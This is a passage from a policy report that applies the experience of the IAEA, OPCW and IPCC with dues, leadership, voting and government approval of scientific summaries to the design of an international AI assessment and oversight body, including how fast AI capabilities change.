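Members have also been paying late. By May 2026 they owed the regular budget €124.2 million, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025, according to the EU (2026). In June the Director General warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year (EU, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The agency was still operating in September, but the crisis continued.

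The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's dues, and Tilemann and Carlson call both countries' late payments "bullying behaviour". A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so a government can pay many months late every year without penalty. Tilemann and Carlson do not identify a decision that the agency changed as a result, so the late payments are evidence of pressure but not yet of politicisation. The motive is also uncertain, since a government may pay late because of its own budget calendar. At the UN, however, China has delayed its payments until late in the year to gain leverage, according to Deseret News' *United Nations faces imminent financial crisis* (2026).

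Unpaid contributions can stop inspectors' work even if nobody asks them to change a finding. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical weapons and oversees their destruction, was short of a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026. By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The unpaid €13.6 million would explain about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already spent an €8 million reserve, and its head planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors had found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons after the fall of Bashar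 al-Assad.

### The choice of leaders

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, became chairman of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke openly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001, shortly after George W. Bush became president, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. An American environmental group obtained the memo and published it in April 2002. By then the US government was supporting Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and that month the panel's member governments elected him by 76 votes to 49.

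The memo shows that someone in the oil industry wanted Watson removed, but not that it determined American policy or the outcome of the vote. Many developing countries had their own reason to vote for Pachauri, since the panel had never had a chairman from one of them. Watson's term was also ending, so governments were free to choose someone else. If the aim was to soften the panel's conclusions, it failed. The 2007 assessment, under Pachauri, called the warming of the climate unequivocal and attributed it to human activity with more confidence than the previous assessment had. Hundreds of authors write the conclusions, and the chairman has limited control over them.

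Three days after Watson's defeat, the OPCW's members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its Director-General, José Bustani, who had three years of his term left. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and had threatened to withhold its dues. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty banning chemical weapons, which would have sent inspectors there and complicated the case for war. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but did not reinstate him. It held that governments cannot end the fixed term of an agency's head at their discretion, because that would destroy the independence of the post. This case is much stronger than Watson's because the tribunal found that the members had broken the rules.

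Governments can also influence a leader who wants something from them. Rafael Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General in 2026 while heading the IAEA. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, and Grossi's inspectors were reporting on disputes in which those members had taken sides. Albeu's *After Guterres at the UN* lists the objections to him. Critics thought him too close to Donald Trump and to Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Russia resented his role in Ukraine, China distrusted his ties with Washington, and Iran accused his agency of bias. In the Council's tenth informal poll, seven members voted for him and eight against, including three permanent members, according to Mejor Informado's *Rafael Grossi avanza en su candidatura a la ONU tras votación*.

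The candidacy created a conflict of interest even if Grossi never acted on it. C5N's *Carrera por la Secretaría General de la ONU* reported that Panama's president promised him the country's vote on the Council in recognition of the IAEA's help with a new cancer centre. In August, while late payments by the United States and China threatened his own agency, Grossi said that he did not find the American decision to withhold UN dues "illogical", though he added that the dues were an obligation (*UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, TASS, the Russian state news agency). Albeu does not accuse Grossi of changing any inspection report to win votes. Outsiders cannot rule it out, though, and a ban on seeking another post while in office would have spared the agency the suspicion.

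### The threat to leave

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the next year a group of IAEA members tried to suspend its membership. They could not win the two-thirds majority that suspension required, so they asked the General Conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which took a simple majority, and won by 41 votes to 39. The United States walked out, stopped its payments and reviewed its own membership. It came back in early 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

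Both sides in that dispute acted politically. The majority used a vote on paperwork to get around the rule on suspension, which fits the definition of politicisation. The American threat protected an ally, but it also restored the position that the Statute required. Pressure from a powerful member can therefore lead an agency to follow its own rules as well as to break them.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, saying they "undermine America's independence" and waste money on "ineffective or hostile agendas" (The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*). The list included the IPCC but not the IAEA. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States had long been one of its largest donors. When American payments stopped during Trump's first term, European governments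 gave more. The panel can also survive on little money, because it has a very small permanent staff and does not pay its authors.

The effect on authorship is harder to repair. The US government had already kept its delegates away from an IPCC meeting in February 2025 and ended a contract for staff who supported one of the panel's working groups. It no longer nominates American authors. Observer organisations still can, and a group of American universities has nominated scientists this way, but those scientists must find other funding for travel. The United States also has no delegation present when governments approve a summary, so it has given up its influence over the text and is freer to reject the result.

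### Why agencies accept political members

Defenders of political membership usually argue that a body without governments in it has little influence over them. The IPCC's history partly supports this. In the mid-1980s a small group of scientists, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, advised international organisations on climate change. US officials did not want to leave the subject to such a group and insisted on an intergovernmental panel, which soon replaced it. Kari De Pryck, who has written a history of the IPCC, explains that the United States feared the cost of regulation and wanted to keep control. But the panel also tied governments to the conclusions they approved. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty, said the panel had made the treaty possible by educating officials. The older group did not last long enough to show what independent scientists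 could have achieved.

An agency whose members are governments can still resist pressure from them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March that year, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this, and that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that ElBaradei was wrong. American investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and confirmed that the programme had not resumed. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei but found too little support, and the IAEA's Board reappointed him.

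The IAEA could resist US pressure because its inspectors had collected their own evidence in Iraq. Other powerful members, including France and Russia, also opposed the war, so the United States could not isolate the agency. ElBaradei's findings did not prevent the invasion, but they gave other governments evidence that the case for it was weak.

Agencies have occasionally put pressure on a member in return. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization refused to let an American official take up a post as deputy head until the United States paid its dues, Reuters reported. Withholding a senior post gives an agency leverage over a government that wants influence in it, but would give little over one that was ready to leave.

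### Seats and votes in an AI agency

An AI agency would probably need to reserve board seats for the countries that host frontier developers, because those countries would otherwise have little reason to join. The IAEA's method of designating the most advanced states would suit a changing industry better than a fixed list of countries. The founders could update the seats every few years by a published formula, which would avoid the problem with the IAEA board enlargement that members approved in 1999. A state with a reserved seat should not be able to vote on its own case.

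A supermajority rule would protect members against a narrow political majority, but its effect depends on how it treats abstentions. The IAEA counts only votes for and against. On that basis, the Board's resolutions on Iran of September 2005, February 2006, June 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 would all have passed a two-thirds test. Four of the five would have failed if the rule had required two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes. These include the September 2026 resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, which received 23 votes in favour. Members that only wanted to stay out of the dispute would have blocked that resolution by abstaining.

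Weighted voting would give large members more votes. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, a quota determines both what a member must contribute and most of its votes (IMF, 2026). The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. If an AI institution weighted votes by computing power, the United States would have about three-quarters of the votes, on the estimate that Gomes cites, and could pass almost anything by itself.

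A better arrangement would use different majorities for different decisions. The board could require a large majority to change the rules or the budget, but only a simple majority of votes cast to publish a finding or call a meeting.

### Rules for the agency's head

With a single term of about seven years, the head would not have to please members to win reappointment. Bustani's dismissal shows that a fixed term is not enough. The founding text should also limit dismissal to serious misconduct or incapacity and let an independent panel decide whether either has occurred. A ban on running for another international post should cover the term and perhaps a year or two after it.

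If the agency were part of the UN, the founders would have to decide how much power the Secretary-General had over it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, link the UN's main AI initiatives to António Guterres's leadership and expect his successor to determine whether they keep their momentum. An inspectorate should not depend so much on one person's interest, or on the bargain among the Security Council's permanent members over who becomes Secretary-General. The agency's board could appoint its head from a shortlist drawn up by independent experts.

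### How to pay for it

Suppose an AI agency has an annual budget of €100 million and a reserve equal to one month's spending, about €8.3 million. If a member that pays 25% of the budget leaves, the agency immediately loses €25 million a year, and the remaining members have to pay a third more to replace it. If they don't, the reserve can cover the gap for four months.

| Share of the departing member | Income left | Increase needed from the others | How long the reserve lasts |
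|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | €75 million | 33% | 4 months |
| 10% | €90 million | 11% | 10 months |
| 5% | €95 million | 5% | 20 months |

The member can gain this influence without leaving. Staff who know that a quarter of their jobs depend on one government may avoid offending it even if nobody asks them to.

Compulsory dues are better than voluntary gifts because the agency can plan around them and no donor can attach conditions. The founders could cap each member's share at 10%, but the other members would have to pay more or accept a smaller agency. The founders could also build a larger reserve. The IAEA's staff have proposed raising its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the European Union supports the idea. The reserve would then be about €37 million, less than a third of what members owed in May. For the AI agency in the example, a reserve of six months' spending would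 cover the loss of a 25% contributor for two years.

The agency could also suspend a member's vote after six months of arrears instead of two years. It should be able to keep unspent money as well. Until June 2026, the UN had to credit unspent funds to its members even when the money had never arrived, so a late payment could leave it short of cash and then reduce what it could collect later (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026).

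A levy on AI companies would make the agency less dependent on governments. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers set a precedent, since they collect money directly from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. But few companies train frontier models. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would pay 20%, and the agency would be almost as dependent on any one of them as on the large member in the example. The developers could also jointly threaten to withhold payment, or lobby their governments to cut the levy after an unwelcome finding.

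A levy based on revenue or training compute would create another conflict of interest. The agency would lose income whenever it halted a training run, so it would have a financial interest in the industry's growth even without a mandate to promote it. The founders could avoid this by fixing the agency's budget first and then dividing the cost among companies according to their size. National tax authorities could collect the money and pass it on in full, and the companies would have no vote on the budget. Governments could still interrupt the payments, so the agency would need the levy, compulsory dues from members, and a reserve large enough to survive a dispute with governments or companies.

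## What government approval does to the IPCC's findings

A government that dislikes an IAEA inspector's report can lobby other members or withhold money, but it has no right to edit the report. Governments can change the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers because they approve it line by line. Some critics say the approved text is weaker than the science, while others say the panel exaggerates. Judging either complaint requires knowing who controls the text at each stage.

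### Who controls the text

Each major assessment includes reports from three working groups, covering the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it (mitigation). Experts first meet to draft an outline of each report. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.

Disputes can start with a report's outline. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of how the panel's summaries are produced, describes one over the 2014 mitigation report. Many developed countries wanted the report to examine how climate treaties group countries, and large emitters resisted any heading that would invite this. Governments can also cite the outline in later disputes. In 2018 Saudi Arabia objected to passages on countries' climate pledges in a special report on 1.5°C of warming, saying the panel had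 agreed to leave them out. The passages stayed, and Saudi Arabia put its disagreement on record.

Governments can nominate authors but not appoint them. The Bureau can also choose experts nobody nominated if it knows their publications. The authors write a first draft, which other experts normally review for eight weeks. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to review a second draft. Two to four review editors per chapter oversee how the authors deal with the comments, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers.

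Meanwhile, the working group's co-chairs and a team of authors condense more than 1,000 pages into a summary of about 30. Governments send written comments on the summary too, then meet the authors for about five days to approve it. A Synthesis Report later combines the work of all three groups.

| Text | How governments endorse it | Their power over the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | They agree on it before the authors start | Full |
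| Chapters | They accept the report as a whole | Comments only, since the authors are responsible for the content |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report | They adopt it section by section | They can ask the authors for changes |
| Summary for Policymakers | They approve it line by line | Every sentence needs their agreement |

Authors can refuse a change to the summary that contradicts their chapters. The rules provide only that the leading authors "should be consulted", but an approved summary has to be consistent with the full report, and in practice the authors judge whether a proposed sentence is. They have much less protection against deletions, because a summary that omits a finding is still consistent with the chapters. A government can therefore remove a true sentence more easily than it can insert a false one, and although the deleted finding stays in the chapters, few officials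 will read it there.

No government has a formal veto over a sentence. Governments must do their best to reach consensus, but if they judge it impossible, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk by the IPCC's chair, quotes this rule (Skea, 2025). In 2007, a sentence about the future share of nuclear power stayed in the mitigation summary with a footnote recording Austria's dissent. Skea's examples from the latest assessment are instead footnotes that explain a disputed term. Delegates seem to prefer wording that everyone can accept, and they can usually find it by making the sentence vague enough.

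### What changes between the draft and the approved text

*Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* retells climate scientist Michael Mann's account of a two-day argument in 1995 over one word in an IPCC summary. Delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected to the statement that humans had an "appreciable" influence on the climate, and the word ended up as "discernible". "Discernible" is weaker, because an influence can be large enough to detect but too small to matter.

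In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the approved texts for all eight summaries in the 2007 and 2014 assessments. Every summary grew longer during approval, by 17% to 53%. In the 2014 assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

The researchers also counted 886 individual changes to the 2014 summary on impacts and classified the purposes of each. IPCC authors made 598 of them before the approval session, largely in reply to written comments and mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session dealt more often with policy relevance, emphasis and the choice of examples. Only about 6% of the purposes recorded for the session concerned how strongly a finding was qualified.

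These counts contradict the idea that delegates mainly cut and weaken, but they are not conclusive, because adding caveats also makes a sentence longer. The counts also can't include any sentences that authors never wrote because they expected an objection. Christopher Field, one of the study's authors, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The team published its full list of changes, so others can check the classification.

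IPCC authors sometimes respond to an expected objection by preparing better evidence. The 2013 summary on physical science included the finding that warming rises almost in line with total carbon dioxide emissions. This implies a fixed "carbon budget" for any temperature limit, and China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it. According to *Changing climate change*, the IPCC authors knew from review comments that the finding would be controversial and had prepared the supporting chapter accordingly. Governments approved this part of the summary last, and Mach and colleagues found that it grew from 145 words to 275.

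### The Berlin session of 2014

The mitigation summary fared worse when governments met in Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, soon published a letter of complaint to the working group's co-chairs. He wrote that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the section on his subject because they would not approve text that made any of them uncomfortable. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers.

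The word counts largely support him. Mach and colleagues found that the section shrank from 677 words to 233, a cut of 66%. The summary as a whole grew by 27%, but it lost three figures and ten parts of figures that showed emissions for groups of countries by region or income.

Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement at the time, and the way countries were grouped could affect who would have to cut emissions. *The Politics of Approval* reproduces governments' written comments, which show the same division between developed and developing countries. Developed countries wanted more about coal use in Asia and about present and future emissions, while developing countries wanted more about historical responsibility. One developing country asked the authors to delete a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions in countries without targets under the Kyoto Protocol.

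David Victor, a political scientist who helped lead another chapter, argued in the journal *Science* that the need for agreement had kept useful country comparisons out of the summary. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair, defended the session. He compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators, and stressed that governments had accepted the full report with the disputed figures in it. A third group, led by Navroz Dubash, pointed out that no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. That is a fair objection to any single figure, but the summary could have addressed it by showing several groupings. Delegates removed the figures instead, and policymakers who read only the summary learned less about where emissions were growing.

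The complaint came up again over the 2023 Synthesis Report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the report's message during government approval. Even so, the approved summary attributes global warming "unequivocally" to human activities. Governments no longer dispute that finding in the summaries and now argue mainly about what it implies and for whom.

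### One objection among 190

A small model explains why a rule of unanimity weakens a text even when every government is reasonable. Suppose that a sentence passes only if nobody objects, and that each of *n* governments objects independently with probability *p*. The chance that the sentence passes is then:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose each government independently objects to one sentence in 200, and a single objection blocks a sentence. With 20 governments, 90% of sentences would pass, but with 190 only 39% would. For 90% to pass with 190 governments, each government could object to only about one sentence in 1,800.

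Real objections are not independent, because governments negotiate in blocs and tend to dislike the same sentences. If the 190 governments formed ten blocs, and each bloc objected as one with a probability of 0.5%, 95% of the sentences would pass. The model also treats an objection as final, although authors usually offer another wording. For both reasons, it overestimates how much text a summary will lose.

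But the model also doesn't show which topics lose the most text. Suppose a tenth of the sentences are about fossil fuels, one oil exporter objects to 80% of these, and nobody objects to anything else. Overall, 92% of the sentences pass, but only 20% of those about fossil fuels do. A smaller panel would not help if the exporter still had a seat. The Berlin summary looks much more like this example, since it grew overall while one sensitive section lost two-thirds of its words.

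A different decision rule would help more than a smaller membership. If the panel let a sentence stand despite one or two objections and recorded them in footnotes, 93% of the sentences would pass in the first version of the model, with all 190 governments present. The lone oil exporter could no longer remove any of them. The IPCC's rule on deadlock already permits this, as Austria's footnote shows, so the problem is partly how governments use the rule. An AI body could make the footnote automatic, so that a chair would not have to decide mid-session to overrule a powerful member.

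### Caution that starts with the scientists

Governments are not responsible for every understatement. The 2007 assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18–59 cm by the end of the century. According to RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, the authors reached such figures by adding up the contributions from the expansion of warmer water, the melting of glaciers, and the balance of snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. In the warmest scenario, their best estimates were 28 cm, 12 cm and −3 cm, respectively.

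The ice sheets also lose ice when it flows faster into the sea. Observations suggested that faster flow had raised sea level by 0 to 0.7 mm a year from 1993 to 2003, but models could not yet reproduce the process. The authors assumed that this contribution would stay constant, which adds at most 7 cm over a century. They stated in the summary that the range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. Most readers probably remembered the 59 cm without that exclusion.

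Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the search for consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that the published numbers then anchor policymakers' thinking. They thought the basic science was by then credible enough, and that governments needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. A letter in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the working group to understate the risk.

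The letter has a point, because the panel reviews published research and there was little to review. The first serious attempt to estimate the limits of future ice loss of this kind was published in September 2008, according to RealClimate (2008). But the authors chose to print a range with a firm upper end, when they could have left the upper end open or asked specialists for a rough estimate.

Later assessments suggest that governments were not the obstacle. A leaked draft of the next report projected a sea-level rise of 29–82 cm, according to Skeptical Science, and the version that governments approved in 2013 had the same upper figure. In 2021, after the authors had decided to include the extreme case, governments approved a sentence stating that a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

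Brysse and colleagues (2013) see a wider pattern in such cases, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and fear looking like alarmists, so they tend to understate a threat. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the climate scientist James Hansen recalls the response to John Mercer's 1978 warning that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called the warning alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who preached caution were more successful at getting research funding.

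His evidence is his own impression, and he acknowledges that caution has its merits. The pattern also varies, since projections of average temperature have been closer to what happened than those of sea level or Arctic ice. But the incentive he describes is plausible, because a scientist may lose standing at once for raising a false alarm but may never be criticized for understating a slow danger.

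Review can also strengthen authors' habit of avoiding clear statements. A co-author of *Defogging Climate Change Communication* was a lead author of the IPCC's chapter on health, and in his experience the long exchange of drafts and critical comments can have this effect. Some of those comments come from governments, but many come from other scientists.

The two kinds of understatement need different remedies. To limit dilution by governments, a panel can publish the authors' draft next to the approved text, or make it harder to delete a finding. Neither step would have changed the 2007 sea-level range. To correct for scientists' caution, a panel would have to require its authors to describe the worst plausible outcome separately from the likely one, and to state how much evidence there is for the worst one. AI assessors will need such a rule even more, because the most serious harms people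 fear from AI have not happened and little evidence about them has been published.

### Errors in the other direction

The 2007 report on impacts seriously exaggerated how soon the Himalayan glaciers would disappear. A paragraph in its chapter on Asia gave 2035 as a likely date, but the glaciers would take far longer to melt. The chapter's authors had relied on a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. In January 2010 the panel's leaders, in a statement that Skea reproduces, called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and regretted that the authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence.

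The date appeared in one paragraph of a 938-page volume and not in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments had never approved it line by line. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had rightly questioned the passage, but the authors did not deal properly with their comments.

After the error became public, the IPCC and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council published its review at the end of August 2010, as Hicks and Ward note. It found that the 2007 summary on impacts expressed high confidence in some statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. It recommended giving review editors more authority, adopting a policy on conflicts of interest and correcting errors faster. It also recommended that governments comment on summaries in writing before an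 approval session, so that less would depend on a few exhausting days.

The panel adopted most of the reforms in 2011 and 2012. IPCC (2011) contains decisions on the review process and the approval sessions. Skea lists the main results as revised procedures with a protocol for errors, new rules on management, a conflict-of-interest policy and a communications strategy. The written comments seem useful, since authors made two-thirds of the changes to the 2014 summary on impacts before the delegates met. But the reforms dealt mainly with mistakes by authors. The review took place four years before the Berlin session, and the reforms did not stop delegates from deleting a sound finding there.

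Critics also say that the panel pressures scientists to conform. In 2009 someone published emails taken from a British climate research centre. In one, Phil Jones, who led a chapter of the 2007 report, proposed keeping two papers out of the report. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* links the affair to growing distrust of the panel. Both papers did appear in the report, so if Jones was serious, he failed, but the email shows that an author may be tempted to exclude papers. The panel's rules require authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, but the rule is weakened because the same authors decide which views are valid.

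The most systematic evidence of exaggeration comes from a preprint by Galiani and colleagues. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the panel, describes it in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* but calls the results preliminary. The team used three language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC documents and newspapers on a scale from −2 to +2. A positive score meant that the later text emphasised the more severe end of a range. The average shift from the Technical Summary, a longer document that governments do not approve line by line, to the Summary for Policymakers was 0.08 to 0.26 points, or 4–13% of the maximum.

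If this holds up, the shorter summaries are slightly more alarming than the longer ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that governments mostly tone them down. But the result does not show who caused the shift, because authors write the first draft of the Summary for Policymakers and may choose the most striking findings before any delegate reads it. The preprint also does not refute the "least drama" argument, although Pielke believes it does. Galiani and colleagues compared IPCC texts with one another, while Brysse and colleagues compared projections with what later happened. They could both be right if summaries stress the upper end of ranges that are themselves too low.

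### Whether approval commits governments

The IPCC (2024) defends approval on the grounds that line-by-line discussion makes the summary clearer and that government endorsement adds to its authority. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes governments active participants and gives them a sense of owning the content. If this later restrains their negotiators, some weakening of the text may be worth accepting.

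There is some evidence that the approved summary affects governments. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, note that governments in the UN climate talks usually do not question the view they have approved. Delegates also fight hard over the wording, which would be wasted effort if the summary had no effect on them.

In 2018, however, four governments did not treat approval as endorsement. When governments approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming that October, the United States stated that approval should not be understood as its endorsement of all the findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, although they had let the summary pass. The conference's decision welcomed only the report's "timely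 completion". The American statement does suggest that officials thought approval might commit them to the findings unless they said otherwise.

Findings can also reach negotiators without line-by-line approval. A table in a chapter of the 2007 mitigation report set out how much developed and developing countries might each have to limit their emissions. Negotiators discussed it at that year's climate conference in Bali but eventually rejected the approach, according to *The Politics of Approval*. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a stronger example. Governments do not approve its scientific panel's assessments line by line, yet they have tightened the treaty several times based on them. But they had an easier task, because substitutes were available and only a few companies made the harmful chemicals.

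Approval therefore seems to make it awkward for a government to deny certain facts during a negotiation. There is little evidence that it makes a government act on those facts, and the ozone case suggests that governments will act on unapproved findings if action is cheap enough. A proper test would compare how findings that governments approved and similar findings that they deleted were treated in later negotiations. The figures cut in Berlin would be a good place to start, since they are still in the full report.

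For an AI institution, whether government approval helps depends on the kind of finding. Approval could help a periodic summary of what researchers know about AI risks, since states that later negotiate limits would start from the same facts. It would not help a finding that a particular model has crossed a capability threshold, because line-by-line approval would let the country that hosts the developer weaken or delete the finding before governments met. The Call's sponsors want such a finding to bring governments together. The experts should publish such findings on their own authority, and any government that disagrees can attach its reasons.

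## How to assess AI science quickly without losing governments

Even a finding that governments have not weakened can come too late to be useful. CarbonCopy points out that the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle lasted nearly eight years, from October 2015 to July 2023. AI changes too quickly for such a long cycle. But governments rely on IPCC reports partly because of the long process behind them, so anyone designing a faster assessment has to decide which steps it can skip.

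### The dispute over the seventh assessment

An IPCC assessment takes years partly because there is so much to read. According to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues' *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers worked through tens of thousands of scientific articles in the sixth cycle and produced about 8,000 pages. In the seventh cycle, which began in July 2023, governments also cannot agree when the reports should come out.

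The scientists who lead the IPCC's three working groups proposed that governments approve their reports in May, June and August 2028, according to Climate Analytics' *IPCC input into the second Global Stocktake still on the table* (2025). Governments usually adopt such a timetable in minutes, but this one matters more because they are due to review their progress under the Paris Agreement in November 2028. Most countries, including the least developed countries and small island states, want the reports ready by then. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want to move the reports on impacts and mitigation to 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

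Each side accuses the other of playing politics. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor quoted in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), says some countries are using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Supporters of the 2028 date note that large oil producers are among those asking for more time. Russia's economy ministry replies that timing the reports to suit a negotiation would endanger the panel's independence. Kenya is not a large oil producer, but it also wants a longer schedule. Its delegate, Joyce Kimutai, argues that a very quick process would not be inclusive. Scientists in poorer countries may struggle to take time off from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work.

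Kenya's concern is real, but a later date would not pay for staff. Climate Analytics, which supports the 2028 date, reports that an offer of longer review periods with fewer overlaps did not satisfy the opponents. The dispute has also been hard to take part in for some of the countries that a later date is supposed to protect. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), governments added the timetable to the agenda on the first day of the March 2026 session in Bangkok, after some poorer countries had decided not to come. The October session in Addis Ababa ran past its scheduled end, which made it hard for small delegations to stay.

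In Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's reports. On 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, as reported in Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). They also postponed funding for some of the meetings that the main reports depend on, according to UA.News, which relayed an article by Climate Home News.

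The IPCC sets its schedule by consensus, so a few governments that could not change a finding can still delay it until after the meeting where it would matter. Some governments would have similar motives to delay findings about AI, but drafters can remove the opportunity by writing the schedule into the new institution's founding text. The UN General Assembly did this for the UN's scientific panel on AI in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which calls for one summary report every year.

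### How far AI moves during one assessment

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019 overall. Later estimates of the doubling time by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are close to four months.

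If the horizon doubles every four months, a yearly report spans three doublings, so the horizon is eight times longer when the next edition appears. A six-year cycle spans 18 doublings, an increase of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000 times. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years | Growth in 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 4,096 times | about 17 million times |
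| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times | about 262,000 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 35 times | about 1,250 times |

The figures for six years are extrapolations, not forecasts. Eighteen doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about 130 years of full-time work, and nobody has evidence that the trend will continue that far. Past measurements are a safer guide. METR measured a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is about a 200-fold increase in just under three years. A three-year assessment that started with evidence about GPT-4 would have been published around the time Opus 4.6 was released.

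The recent readings are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. That makes little difference here, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress. More seriously, METR's tasks have become too short for the strongest models. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable, and in May it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, which doesn't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

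The measure also covers only part of what assessors need to know. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have a clear test of success, so they provide little evidence about how chatbots affect mental health or whether AI will reduce employment. A model that succeeds at a task half the time may also be too unreliable to use for it.

Some findings about AI stay true for much longer than others. A statement that no model can carry out a certain cyberattack may be wrong within months. But the UN panel found that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*), and that has been true for years. Assessors therefore need to frequently update their findings on what models can do, but they can take longer to study why models fail and how they affect society.

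### The two assessments that already exist

The older of the two is the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full report came out in early 2025, and 96 experts worked on it, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). The team issued two short updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026.

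Britain chose Yoshua Bengio as the report's chair and gave him full editorial control. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated an advisory panel, whose members could comment on drafts and publish a dissent but could not block the text. In 2024 the Irish member published a dissent complaining that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". The objection led to a brief note and the report came out on time, whereas at the IPCC it might have taken a night of negotiation.

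The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and a wider membership. The General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, must disclose conflicts of interest and elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. The Secretary-General selected them from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications.

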